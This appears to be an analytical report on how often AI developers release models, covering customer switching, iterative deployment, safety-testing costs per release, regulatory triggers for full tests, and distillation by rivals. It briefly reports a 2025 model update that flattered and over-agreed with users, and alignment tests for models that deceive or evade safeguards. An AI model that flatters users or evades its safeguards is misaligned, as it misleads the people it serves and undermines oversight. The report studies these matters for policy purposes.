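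Customers often switch to a newer model from the same company. In Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet models' traffic in its first full month, although customers could still use the older versions. Opus 4.7 had about a quarter of the Opus models' traffic in April, the month it was released. By updating its own models, Anthropic keeps customers who might otherwise have switched to a rival's newer model.

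Customers also switch companies. OpenAI's share of spending on the gateway tripled between March and April 2026, to 12%. Vercel linked this to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 came out only a week before the end of April and can explain little of the rise. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that DeepSeek processed less than 1% of the gateway's tokens in April, but more than any other company except Anthropic in July. Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants fell by more than half in one month, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek.

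Tunguz (2026), an investor, likewise found that many customers soon leave a model. The share who stay through the first months is between those of mobile games and social networks, while software companies keep roughly 90% early on. Some of the customers a model loses may have moved to the same developer's next version.

### Why Vercel's customers are unusual

Vercel's May 2026 figures covered more than 200,000 teams, but all of them had chosen a service designed for switching between models. Vercel's *AI Gateway is now generally available* advertises the service as a way to use the best model at any moment and avoid dependence on one supplier. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in July that businesses had largely stopped building everything on one developer's models (CXM, 2026). He may be right, but Vercel benefits if other businesses believe him. Businesses tied more closely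 to one developer will probably switch models more slowly.

The figures also count tokens rather than customers, so they mainly reflect the heaviest users. Teams on Vercel making more than 10 million requests a month regularly used 35 models on average, while those making 1,000 to 10,000 used three. A team that already uses 35 models can try another with little effort.

Heavy users are unusual businesses, but they provide most of the revenue. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) used data from the payments company Ramp to estimate that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the firms in its data. In October 2026, the median firm in that top 1% of AI spenders spent $10,200 per employee, compared with $16.32 at the median firm overall. Vercel's data may therefore be a fair guide to how quickly revenue can move, even if it is a poor guide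 to how an ordinary customer behaves.

Growth makes traffic look newer than it would if the number of customers stayed the same. The gateway's token volume grew 29% in June 2026, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Suppose it grew at that rate for two months, all the new traffic went to new models and no existing customer switched. New models would then have 1 − 1/1.29², or about 40%, of the traffic, and the older models' share would take about 12 weeks to halve. A half-life of six weeks is shorter than that, so some customers must be switching, but growth could account for a good part of the decline in the older models' share.

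Some customers switch models only because the old one is being withdrawn, so their switching isn't evidence of what they want. 新智元 reported that OpenAI would withdraw GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on October 14, less than six months after its release. By then, OpenAI had issued nine notices in 2026 about withdrawing more than 40 older models and features. Databricks' *Retired models policy* gives pay-per-use customers until December 11, 2026, to stop using GPT-5, and redirects requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to its successor from November 19.

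### Learning from users

Developers can test only a tiny part of what people will do with a model. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding it, while users who hold 100 million conversations a day will encounter it about 100 times a day. Some will complain or give the answer a low rating, so the developer gets a report of the fault and sometimes an example for training the next version.

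Learning from users is a better argument for releasing early than for taking small steps, because a developer that launches once a year also learns from its users. Frequent releases do keep those lessons current, whereas after a year the next model may be so different that they no longer apply.

But some problems take longer to appear than the six or eight weeks between releases. People had used GPT-4o for 15 months before OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025 and discovered how attached to it many of them were. If OpenAI had replaced the model every two months, it might have found out sooner, or the attachment might never have grown strong enough to notice.

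### Customers who skip an update

Customers have to do some work to benefit from a new version, and at some point they stop keeping up. In IT之家's account of the CNBC story from September 2026, Zhen Lu, the chief executive of the cloud company Runpod, called "model fatigue" a real problem and said companies had to keep promoting themselves to be noticed. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the start-up Clockwork Systems, said it might test only five of ten candidate models for a task because the tests use valuable computing power, though he thought even small updates mattered. Comments from a handful of executives are thin evidence of how common the fatigue is.

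A new version can break software that worked with the old one. According to 新智元, some requests that worked with Claude Opus 5 produced errors with Opus 5.5, which appeared two months later. The default effort setting also fell from high to medium, which changed cost and quality for anyone who had not chosen a setting. Instructions can go out of date too. Developers used to tell a model to check its work, but Opus 5 already does this and checks too much if told to. O'Reilly noted that Opus 4.7 divides text into more tokens than its predecessor, so customers who pay by the token pay more for the same text, even at the same price per token.

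The software company GitLab treats switching to a new model as a project. In GitLab's *Model Migration Process*, each team evaluates the new model on its own features, introduces it gradually, monitors the results and then updates the documentation. If a developer is going to withdraw a model, GitLab aims to finish replacing it at least two to four weeks before the cutoff.

Whether this work saves money depends mainly on the customer's size. In a demonstration by Anthropic's Lance Martin, which 新智元 describes, each customer-service ticket cost 2.45 cents with Opus 4.8, 2.02 cents with Opus 5.5 and the same instructions, and 1.83 cents with Opus 5.5 and revised instructions. A business with a million tickets a month would save $6,200 a month by switching models and revising its instructions. If retesting its software takes $20,000 of staff time, it would need more than three months to recover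 the expense, and another version would probably appear before then. It might sensibly upgrade only every second or third time. A business with ten million tickets a month would recover the same expense in about ten days and could take every update.

Subscribers to a developer's own apps get new versions automatically, but the developer gains little from a version that most of its smaller business customers skip. The developer can make upgrading easier by having new models accept the same requests as old ones, though this makes a release more expensive.

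Other customers do not want the best model, however often a new one is released. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) looked at the most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter between November 2025 and May 2026, and found that 84% of tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the best one available that week. In one week of August 2026, six models handled 80% of that traffic. They scored about 77% as high as the frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, at one-fortieth of the price of Claude Fable 5. A month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens used on Anthropic's models and 11% of the spending on them, according to Ramp data that Tunguz cites. The OpenRouter data exclude use through developers' own services, where the best models are probably more popular.

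Spending is more concentrated than token use. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that models with published weights handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August but received only 14% of the estimated spending. Closed models therefore earned about eight times as much per token. A developer of closed models can lose most of the token volume and still have a strong reason to improve its best model often, provided that customers with difficult work keep paying.

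Customers who favor cheap models also adopt new ones, and many switch quickly to whichever model meets their needs for less. DeepSeek's V4 Flash was the most-used model on the gateway in July, and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 joined the most popular models two weeks after its release. This switching also rewards frequent releases, but the improvement can be a lower price instead of greater capability.

### Early releases on Hugging Face

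Pressure to release first might also make models worse. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) looked for this effect on Hugging Face, where people publish adapted versions of open models. They borrowed the idea from Hill and Stein, who found that structural biologists finished the most promising projects faster and did them less well because they feared someone else would publish first.

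Liu and colleagues started with popular base models from 2024 and collected 66,935 adaptations of 805 of them, all published within a year of the base model. They used the number of "likes" as their measure of quality and fitted this equation:

log(likes) = −0.0011 × days since the base model's release − 0.0665 × log(adaptations of the same base that week) + 0.2988 × log(own downloads) + 0.0597 × log(base model's downloads) + an adjustment for the base model's release month + noise

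An adaptation released 100 days later than another therefore had about 10% fewer likes, if all else was equal. Twice as many competing adaptations in the same week went with about 5% fewer. The effect of timing was negative in 11 of the 12 months studied, and that of crowding in 10. (One sentence in the paper's results associates shorter waits with fewer likes, but the equation points the other way.)

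The finding supports releasing early, at least for people who want attention. It does not show whether rushing makes models worse, because likes measure popularity and Liu and colleagues did not test the models.

Even the advantage of being early may be partly due to how likes were counted. All of them were counted on a single day in February 2026, so adaptations published later had less time to collect them. The equation adjusts for downloads, which also build up over time, but this may not remove the whole effect. Most of the adaptations also probably cost very little to make compared with a frontier model, so the temptation to rush them is different. A direct test would compare the faults found in frontier models released after short and long preparation.

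### Iterative deployment and the commercial motive

OpenAI also defends frequent releases as a safety measure. Under its policy of iterative deployment, the company releases increasingly capable systems in stages so that it can learn from each one and society has time to adjust. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes a blog post in which OpenAI wrote that it had come to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive through steady improvement rather than in a single leap, and that it wanted to learn about safety from systems already in use.

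In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In the post, the company called this "outsized caution" and blamed its earlier belief in a sudden breakthrough.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company had misdescribed its history. Brundage argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed it given what people knew at the time. The release schedule supports this, since OpenAI released four versions of increasing size over nine months in 2019 and watched for misuse between them.

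The disagreement is about what the time between releases is for. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, looking for harm before releasing each larger version, and could have stopped. If a company regards such waiting as a mistake, iterative deployment can come to mean only releasing often and fixing problems later. OpenAI's defenders can reply that GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless and that the delay taught the company little it would not have learned anyway, though a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small.

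The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new view fits its commercial strategy well. A company interested only in revenue would also release often, so frequent releases are not evidence of a safety motive. The safety argument may still be right, and a practice that also makes money is more likely to last.

Cases where the safety and commercial motives conflict, or where one is missing, are more informative. GPT-2 is one of the best examples, because OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019 and still released the model in stages. OpenAI weakened its best evidence that it would deploy iteratively for safety alone when it dismissed that decision as excessive. The argument for gradual release has also persuaded Ilya Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, sells nothing.

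In August 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra until it had new safeguards, although the delay put revenue at risk. That suggests a safety motive, but OpenAI may also have been protecting its business. Its models had just been involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and a second incident could have hurt the company more than a late launch.

A developer that says it releases often for safety could make that claim easier to test by announcing in advance what it hopes to learn from a release, how long it will watch, and which findings would delay the next version. Outsiders could then check whether it waited when those findings appeared, especially if a rival had just taken the lead. The time between releases is another clue to the developer's motive. If analyzing one model's problems takes three months, a developer focused on safety should wait at least that long before the next release, while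 one focused on revenue may still want to release after six weeks.

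## What each extra release costs in safety testing

A developer has to test a new version before it can learn from its users. A company that updates its best model eight times a year must decide eight times how much of that testing to repeat. Testing gives developers a reason to release less often if small updates need nearly as much work as large ones, but a reason to divide progress into small steps if the rules let small updates skip most of that work.

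### The work behind one release

Much of the work is testing whether the model could help someone cause a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, the company's tests follow five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to releasing the weapon, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. A model that refuses such questions would seem less capable than it is, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, which it may have to make specially for the tests.

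Every model the framework covers takes a set of automated tests before release. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest a model has reached a dangerous level. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then looks at the results and can ask for a "deep dive," such as an attack by expert testers or a study in a biology laboratory. OpenAI chose this arrangement partly because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

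Those tests measure a model's capabilities. An alignment assessment checks how the model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes plans for assessments that combine hostile testing with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

Outside testers may repeat some of this work or look for things the developer missed. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that let the US government test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The developer also needs safeguards, such as filters to block dangerous requests and security to prevent theft of the model's weights. Finally, it publishes its results in a safety report called a system card.

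A small step saves much more work on some of these tasks than on others:

| Work | When the developer repeats it | What a small step saves |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests for dangerous abilities | For every version its framework covers | Little, because the tests are the same |
| Expert and laboratory studies | When other results come near a danger level | Often all of it |
| Alignment assessment | Probably for every version, since further training can change behavior | Little |
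| Outside testing | When a law, a framework or the developer calls for it | Often all of it |
| Safeguards | When existing ones no longer fit the model | Most of it |
| System card | For most major releases | Some of the writing |

Developers publish very little about how much money or staff safety testing requires, but there is somewhat better information about how long it takes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given employees and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

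Anthropic has also found frequent testing hard to do well. Its first policy, from 2023, required a full round of tests every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), the company finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. According to the policy's list of changes, the three-month schedule had made teams prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic had an interest in loosening its rule, but its explanation is believable because the company admits a weakness in its earlier testing. In 2026, Anthropic's median release interval was about six weeks, half the three-month interval that had proved too short for a full round of tests.

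### Small updates that add up

A developer that can't test every version fully needs a rule for deciding which ones to test. The obvious rule is to test a version fully when capability has risen by some minimum amount, but the result depends on which earlier model the version is compared with. Suppose a gain of 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) triggers full testing, and a developer releases three updates of 3 points each after a fully tested model. If each update is compared with the release just before it, none triggers full testing, but if the comparison is with the last fully tested model, the second update does, because the gain has reached 6 points.

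| Update | Total gain | Gain over the last release | Gain over the last fully tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3, no full test | 3, no full test |
| Second | 6 | 3, no full test | 6, full test |
| Third | 9 | 3, no full test | 3, no full test |

If the developer compares each update with the last release, no update is large enough to trigger a full test. Its customers end up with a model 9 points above anything it has fully tested, which is nearly eight months of progress at the current rate. If it compares each update with the last fully tested model, the second update triggers a full test, and later updates are compared with that newly tested model.

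OpenAI's five updates between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were about this size. Together they raised the company's score by 8.7 points, but each gained less than 4 points over the previous release. A trigger requiring a 4-point gain over the previous release would have missed them all. If the trigger instead measured the gain over the last fully tested model, GPT-5.3 Codex would have required a test because it scored 6.2 points above GPT-5, but the two later updates would not. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI does not use such a trigger and its framework covers every frontier model it plans to release.

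The longer comparison is also easier to measure, because a total gain of 9 points is much harder to mistake for noise than one of 3. But a rule based only on an overall score would not be enough, since it could miss a jump in one ability, such as breaking into computers.

### What triggers a full test

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before releasing it outside the company, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After another round of training, it compares the new version's features and benchmark scores with those of the last fully assessed version, and it may also run short automated tests for dangerous abilities. If Google makes three small updates in a row without a full assessment, the third comparison therefore covers the changes from all three.

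Google requires another full assessment after a large gain only if it believes the gain could seriously weaken its earlier reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. An earlier version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, required a further assessment after any material gain in performance. The extra condition saves work when a model has improved only at something harmless, such as writing advertisements. But it also gives Google more room to decide that a test is unnecessary, and outsiders can't easily check that decision.

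OpenAI's rule depends mainly on how close a model is to a danger level. Its Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a level whose risks the company's existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include every new frontier model and any incremental update with an "unexpectedly significant" gain in capability. The second example may not cover an update that improves about as much as OpenAI expected, and the framework does not say which earlier model to compare the update with.

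Checking how close each update is to a danger level can catch small steps that add up over several updates. But OpenAI's levels are far apart. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" level if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Once OpenAI has safeguards for the High level, it can release many updates that rely on them before it has to prepare for the Critical level.

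Anthropic publishes its most thorough reports, called Risk Reports, every three to six months rather than with each release. They cover all its public models and some that only its own staff use. Anthropic writes an additional analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. A system card counts as a public analysis.

That last detail could let small gains add up without a thorough review. If Anthropic publishes a system card with each of three updates, it can compare the third with the second, even if the second got only a brief analysis. The Risk Reports limit this problem because they come every three to six months. In that time, the frontier gains 3.5 to 7 points, and Anthropic releases two to four new versions at its 2026 pace. The combined gains can therefore go without a more thorough report for at most half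 a year, but customers may already be using all those versions by the time it appears.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of these reports only if a report both covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can also request a review. Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment, so reviewing every version would take up most of a six-week release interval.

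### Laws that rely on the developer's judgment

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' frameworks helped shape the frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Unsurprisingly, the laws also treat small updates more lightly and leave developers to decide what counts as small.

The most detailed rules are in the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) prepared for the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few that provide the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026, explains how it applies the code. If further training changes a model enough to undermine the case for its safety, OpenAI assesses the risks again and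 updates its report on the model. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It sees no need to do so in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update of the report.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe to another model, or safer.

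The exception for unchanged capabilities uses a sound comparison because it counts all gains since the report was last updated. The exception for an upcoming model is easier to exploit. By Segreto's count, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model about once a month in 2026. A developer at that pace could almost always say that a better model was about a month away, and so never have to make the six-monthly update to the old report, although it would have to report on the better model when it released it.

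The code also requires independent outside evaluators unless a developer shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, so a cheaper version of an existing model should qualify more easily than a real improvement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a similarly safe model is also excused from some of the published summaries, so a very small update can save a developer both an outside evaluation and some paperwork.

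California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial, but the law sets no threshold. OpenAI uses the same kind of model report for California and the EU, so complying with both laws does not double the work.

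Two other states have added requirements that depend less on the number of releases. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The incident rule costs a developer little unless an incident occurs. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may have more records to check at a company with many releases, but the company pays for one audit a year however many models it releases.

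### Thirty days with the government

The White House plan of August 2026, which follows an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, could add much more to the testing burden of each release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a voluntary process in which the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license.

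Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the plan applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but its sources said the plan does not clearly define either condition. The exact threshold is classified, and companies have asked for early notice of whether the models they are developing will be covered, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House has not released the plan itself, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how it treats point releases.

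If the government takes "state of the art" literally, the size of an update won't affect whether it needs a review. A 1-point update to the world's best model would need one, while a company in tenth place could improve its model by 10 points without one. Reviews would then be most expensive for leading companies that release frequently.

During the 30 days, a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed records of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release. If a developer released a model every six weeks and the government reviewed each one for the full period, its staff would have restricted access to their newest model for 30 days out of every 42, or 71% of the time. With one release a year, the figure would be 8%. The restriction matters more as developers use their own models for research.

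The delay to customers is a separate cost, and it is the same for frequent and infrequent releases. In the earlier example, delaying every improvement by a month would cost the developer an extra $10 million a month, whether it releases every six weeks or once a year. The developer can work on the next version while the government looks at the current one, so releases need not be further apart. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

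### How testing rules change the best interval

By the interval formula, a full test for every version favors fewer releases, and a lighter test for small changes favors more. (In a race between two companies, a higher release cost can sometimes have the opposite effect.)

Suppose launching a version costs $5 million before any safety testing, a full test adds $15 million, and a light test adds $1 million. The developer gains 14 ECI points a year, and each month's progress again adds $10 million to monthly revenue. The table shows the developer's average monthly loss under three possible rules, counting both release costs and revenue lost by waiting.

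| When the developer must run a full test | Release every month | Release every two months | Release every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every release | $25 million, 12 full tests a year | $20 million, 6 full tests | $25 million, 3 full tests |
| After a gain of 4 points over the last release | $11 million, no full tests | $13 million, no full tests | $25 million, 3 full tests |
| After a gain of 4 points over the last fully tested model | $14.5 million, 3 full tests | $16.5 million, 3 full tests | $25 million, 3 full tests |

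If every release needs a full test, the developer does best by releasing every two months. If only a 4-point change from the last release triggers a full test, the developer does best by releasing monthly and never runs one. A manager looking for the cheapest schedule will arrive at this result without intending to avoid full tests.

If the trigger for a full test is based on the last fully tested model, monthly releases are still the cheapest, but the developer runs three full tests a year however it divides its progress into releases. This costs $3.5 million a month more than avoiding full tests, but much less than fully testing every release, so a regulator could use this rule without forcing developers back to large releases.

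Under this rule, a developer could put off a full test by holding an update just below the trigger or choosing benchmarks that make the gain look small. A time limit would help, such as a full test at least every six months regardless of the scores. Anthropic's October 2024 policy included such a limit. It called for a full round of tests after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the amount of training with its efficiency, or six months of improvements from later training.

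### Whether earlier findings carry over

Small updates may each take less work to test, because more of what the developer learned from the last model still applies. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those it already has. If a small update does take little work to test, testing is a weak reason to hold it back for a larger release.

Small releases would have to be much cheaper to test, though, for the total cost to stay level. A developer that releases every seven weeks has about seven releases a year, so it spends no more on testing than a developer with one yearly release only if testing each release costs about a seventh as much. Safeguards and laboratory studies might be that much cheaper, since a small update often needs no new ones. Automated tests cost about the same to run on any version, so running them for every release keeps the total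 roughly level only if they were cheap to begin with.

The safety work a release requires can also depend more on how close the model is to a danger threshold than on how much it has improved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, ten weeks after Opus 4.5, it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold at which its policy then required a detailed case about the risks of misalignment. But the company was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached that threshold, and it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the Opus 4.6 report five days after the launch. A model that had improved by the same amount but was further from the threshold would not have needed the report.

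GPT-6 Astra also needed a lot of new safety work, although it scored only 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI. Its cyber abilities led OpenAI to monitor every use of the model as an agent, even during training and testing. The company also arranged for government agencies and selected safety organizations to test those abilities. Earlier findings about Sol could not replace this work, because Sol had not raised the same concern.

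Findings about behavior carry over from one release to the next even less reliably. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that kept the same name and hardly changed its benchmark scores, but flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured flattery.

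The objection is therefore strongest for safeguards and for abilities far below a dangerous level, and weakest for alignment, because a developer has to examine the new version to know whether the old alignment results still hold. Small updates still make alignment faults easier to trace, since the developer has fewer recent changes to search for the cause. This probably helped OpenAI identify the problem with GPT-4o quickly.

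### Firefox's move to six-week releases

Software companies faced a similar choice before AI developers did, and the web browser Firefox is one of the best-studied cases. In 2011, its maker, Mozilla, replaced large releases that could take a year or more with a new version every six weeks.

*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests on Firefox between 2006 and 2012, covering five major releases before Mozilla switched to more frequent releases and nine after. Before the switch, Mozilla ran its whole set of tests on a release. Afterward, it tested a narrower range of features but examined the riskiest ones in more depth. It also found it harder to build a large community of volunteer testers and had to hire more contractors.

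The narrower tests did not lead to a clear rise in faults. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) found that users did not report significantly more bugs after Mozilla moved to faster releases, and that Mozilla fixed bugs sooner. But the browser tended to crash earlier after a user started it. Both studies compare one product before and after a change, so other developments at Mozilla in the same years may explain part of their results.

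Mozilla also tested each version for longer than six weeks. A version went through two preliminary editions, each with its own users, while Mozilla worked on later versions. An AI developer can likewise release a model every six weeks and test each one for three months by overlapping the tests. It would need enough staff and chips to test two or three models at once, and it would have to start testing each model before it knew how users had responded to the previous one.

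The comparison with AI is weakest on narrower testing, which saved Mozilla the most work. Programmers know which parts of a browser they have changed, so testers can concentrate on those parts. Further training can alter an AI model's behavior on subjects the developer didn't intend to affect, and the developer has no list of changes to guide its tests. A narrower test is therefore more likely to miss a problem in a model than in a browser.

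Faults in a model can also be harder to detect and fix than faults in a browser. A browser can report a crash automatically, and Mozilla can send out a repair within days. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack will try to hide it, and users whom a model deceives may not realize there is anything to report. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own service, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published.

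## How pauses and early releases use up a lead

Testing takes time as well as money, and rivals may keep working in the meantime. A developer that moves in small steps can therefore lose its lead by pausing to test after each step. It can also lose its lead by releasing each model early, because a release helps rivals catch up. These losses are separate, since a developer can pause without releasing anything or release every model without pausing.

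### The arithmetic of pauses

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and both progress at the same rate when they work. The developer divides its next 12 months of work into four steps. After each step it stops all development for a month to test the new model, while the rival never stops. The table shows each company's progress in months of work from the rival's starting point.

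| End of pause | Months since the start | Developer's progress | Rival's progress | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 months |
| Second | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 month |
| Third | 12 | 12 | 12 | None |
| Fourth | 16 | 15 | 16 | 1 month behind |

If the developer instead makes the whole year's progress in one step and then pauses for a month, it is still two months ahead at the end.

This comparison assumes that a small step needs as long a pause as a large one. If a quarter of the progress needs only a quarter of the testing time, four pauses of about a week add up to the same delay as one pause of a month. The pause a small step needs is probably somewhere in between, as it is for testing costs. If each pause takes two weeks plus another week for every three months of progress, four three-month steps need 12 weeks of pauses in total, while a single one-year step needs six.

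The leader loses less if the rival pauses too. If the rival pauses for two weeks after each of its own steps, the leader loses half as much, and if the rival pauses for a month, as the leader does, the leader loses nothing.

How many pauses a developer can take before losing its lead depends on which rival it is worried about. Models now typically stay in first place for about seven weeks, so a month's pause could use up more than half of a lead over the closest competitor. But Epoch AI found an average lead of seven months over Chinese models, which would cover seven such pauses.

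### When testing does not stop training

The main objection to this arithmetic is that a developer can train its next model while it tests the current one. In the example, every release would then come out a month late, but the delays would not accumulate. The developer would stay three months ahead internally, and its public lead would be two months whether it made one release or forty. Each round of testing reduces the lead further only if it delays development of the next model.

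Testing one release can delay the next even if the developer keeps training in the meantime. Point releases often build on the same pretrained model, so if tests find a serious fault, the developer may have to throw away the training it did during the tests. If there is a one-in-five chance of losing a month's work this way, the developer loses an average of six days per step, much less than the month it would lose by pausing. Tests may also need chips or staff that the next model needs.

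A restriction on internal use, like the one during the 30-day government review, can slow research even if training continues. If the new model would have made research 25% faster, the staff lose about a week of progress in a month without it.

Developers sometimes pause to learn from one model before building a stronger one. If the next model is already half trained by then, it may be too late to apply what they learn to it. So the objection applies to routine testing but not to a developer that waits in order to learn, which is when small steps do the most for safety.

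A developer's computing power can keep growing during a pause, which lets the developer resume at a faster pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period of rapid AI progress that takes 18 months if developers spend half their computing power on research. Halving that share lengthens the period to only 22.1 months. By the same equations, a complete one-month halt at the start would delay the end by about 11 days, and the same halt after month 15 would delay it by about 26 days.

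This doesn't protect a lead, though, because the rival's computing power grows as well. In Gan's calibration, research capacity doubles every year. If both companies have equal capacity, even without pauses a three-month lead shrinks to about a month and a half after a year, because the rival does the same research faster. With the pauses in the table, the leader would have about ten days left after the second pause, instead of a month.

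### What a release gives to rivals

Rivals learn from a release that something is possible, so they can copy an approach with less fear of wasting money. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek may have started work on R1 before it saw o1, so the dates alone do not prove that it learned from OpenAI.

Rivals can also use published scores to see where they are furthest behind and work on that. The catching up that Raman and colleagues measured is consistent with this but could have other explanations.

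The most direct help comes from the model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve one of Alibaba's models. They described this work in November 2024, about two months after the o1 preview came out.

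Companies can do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. Other prompts asked it to grade answers so that another model could learn from the grades.

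Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is the best evidence that a release can help a rival almost immediately, although it comes from Anthropic, the campaign's target.

It also suggests that frequent releases help a distiller more than rare ones, because its source is always up to date. Suppose a rival depends entirely on a leader's public models and takes four months to match each one. If the leader releases a model once a year, the rival is between four and 16 months behind the leader's internal progress, or ten on average. If the leader releases one every seven weeks, the average falls to 4.8 months. Frequent releases therefore shorten the leader's average internal lead by about five months.

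Frequent releases shrink the leader's internal lead but help it keep its public lead. If the leader releases yearly, the rival matches its best public model after four months, and customers see no difference between the two for the next eight. If the leader releases every seven weeks, it has always released something better by the time the rival catches up. A company that cares mainly about sales may accept a smaller internal lead for this reason. A rival that learns nothing from the leader's outputs would improve at the same pace under either schedule, so how much internal lead the company gives up depends on how much distillation contributes to the rival's progress.

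### How much of the catching up is distillation

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model (one with published weights) and found the last time the record-holder was not clearly better than it. The four-month lag reported earlier is the average time since then. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the past record-holder. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more to public ones, so the true lag may be longer.

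These figures combine all the ways of catching up. They still limit how quickly distillation can work in practice, since even developers with access to a leader's outputs usually need months to match it. The lag was also slightly longer than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. One might expect the lag to shrink if distillation were both decisive and growing quickly. But the leaders also sped up during that time, and their followers might have fallen further behind without distillation.

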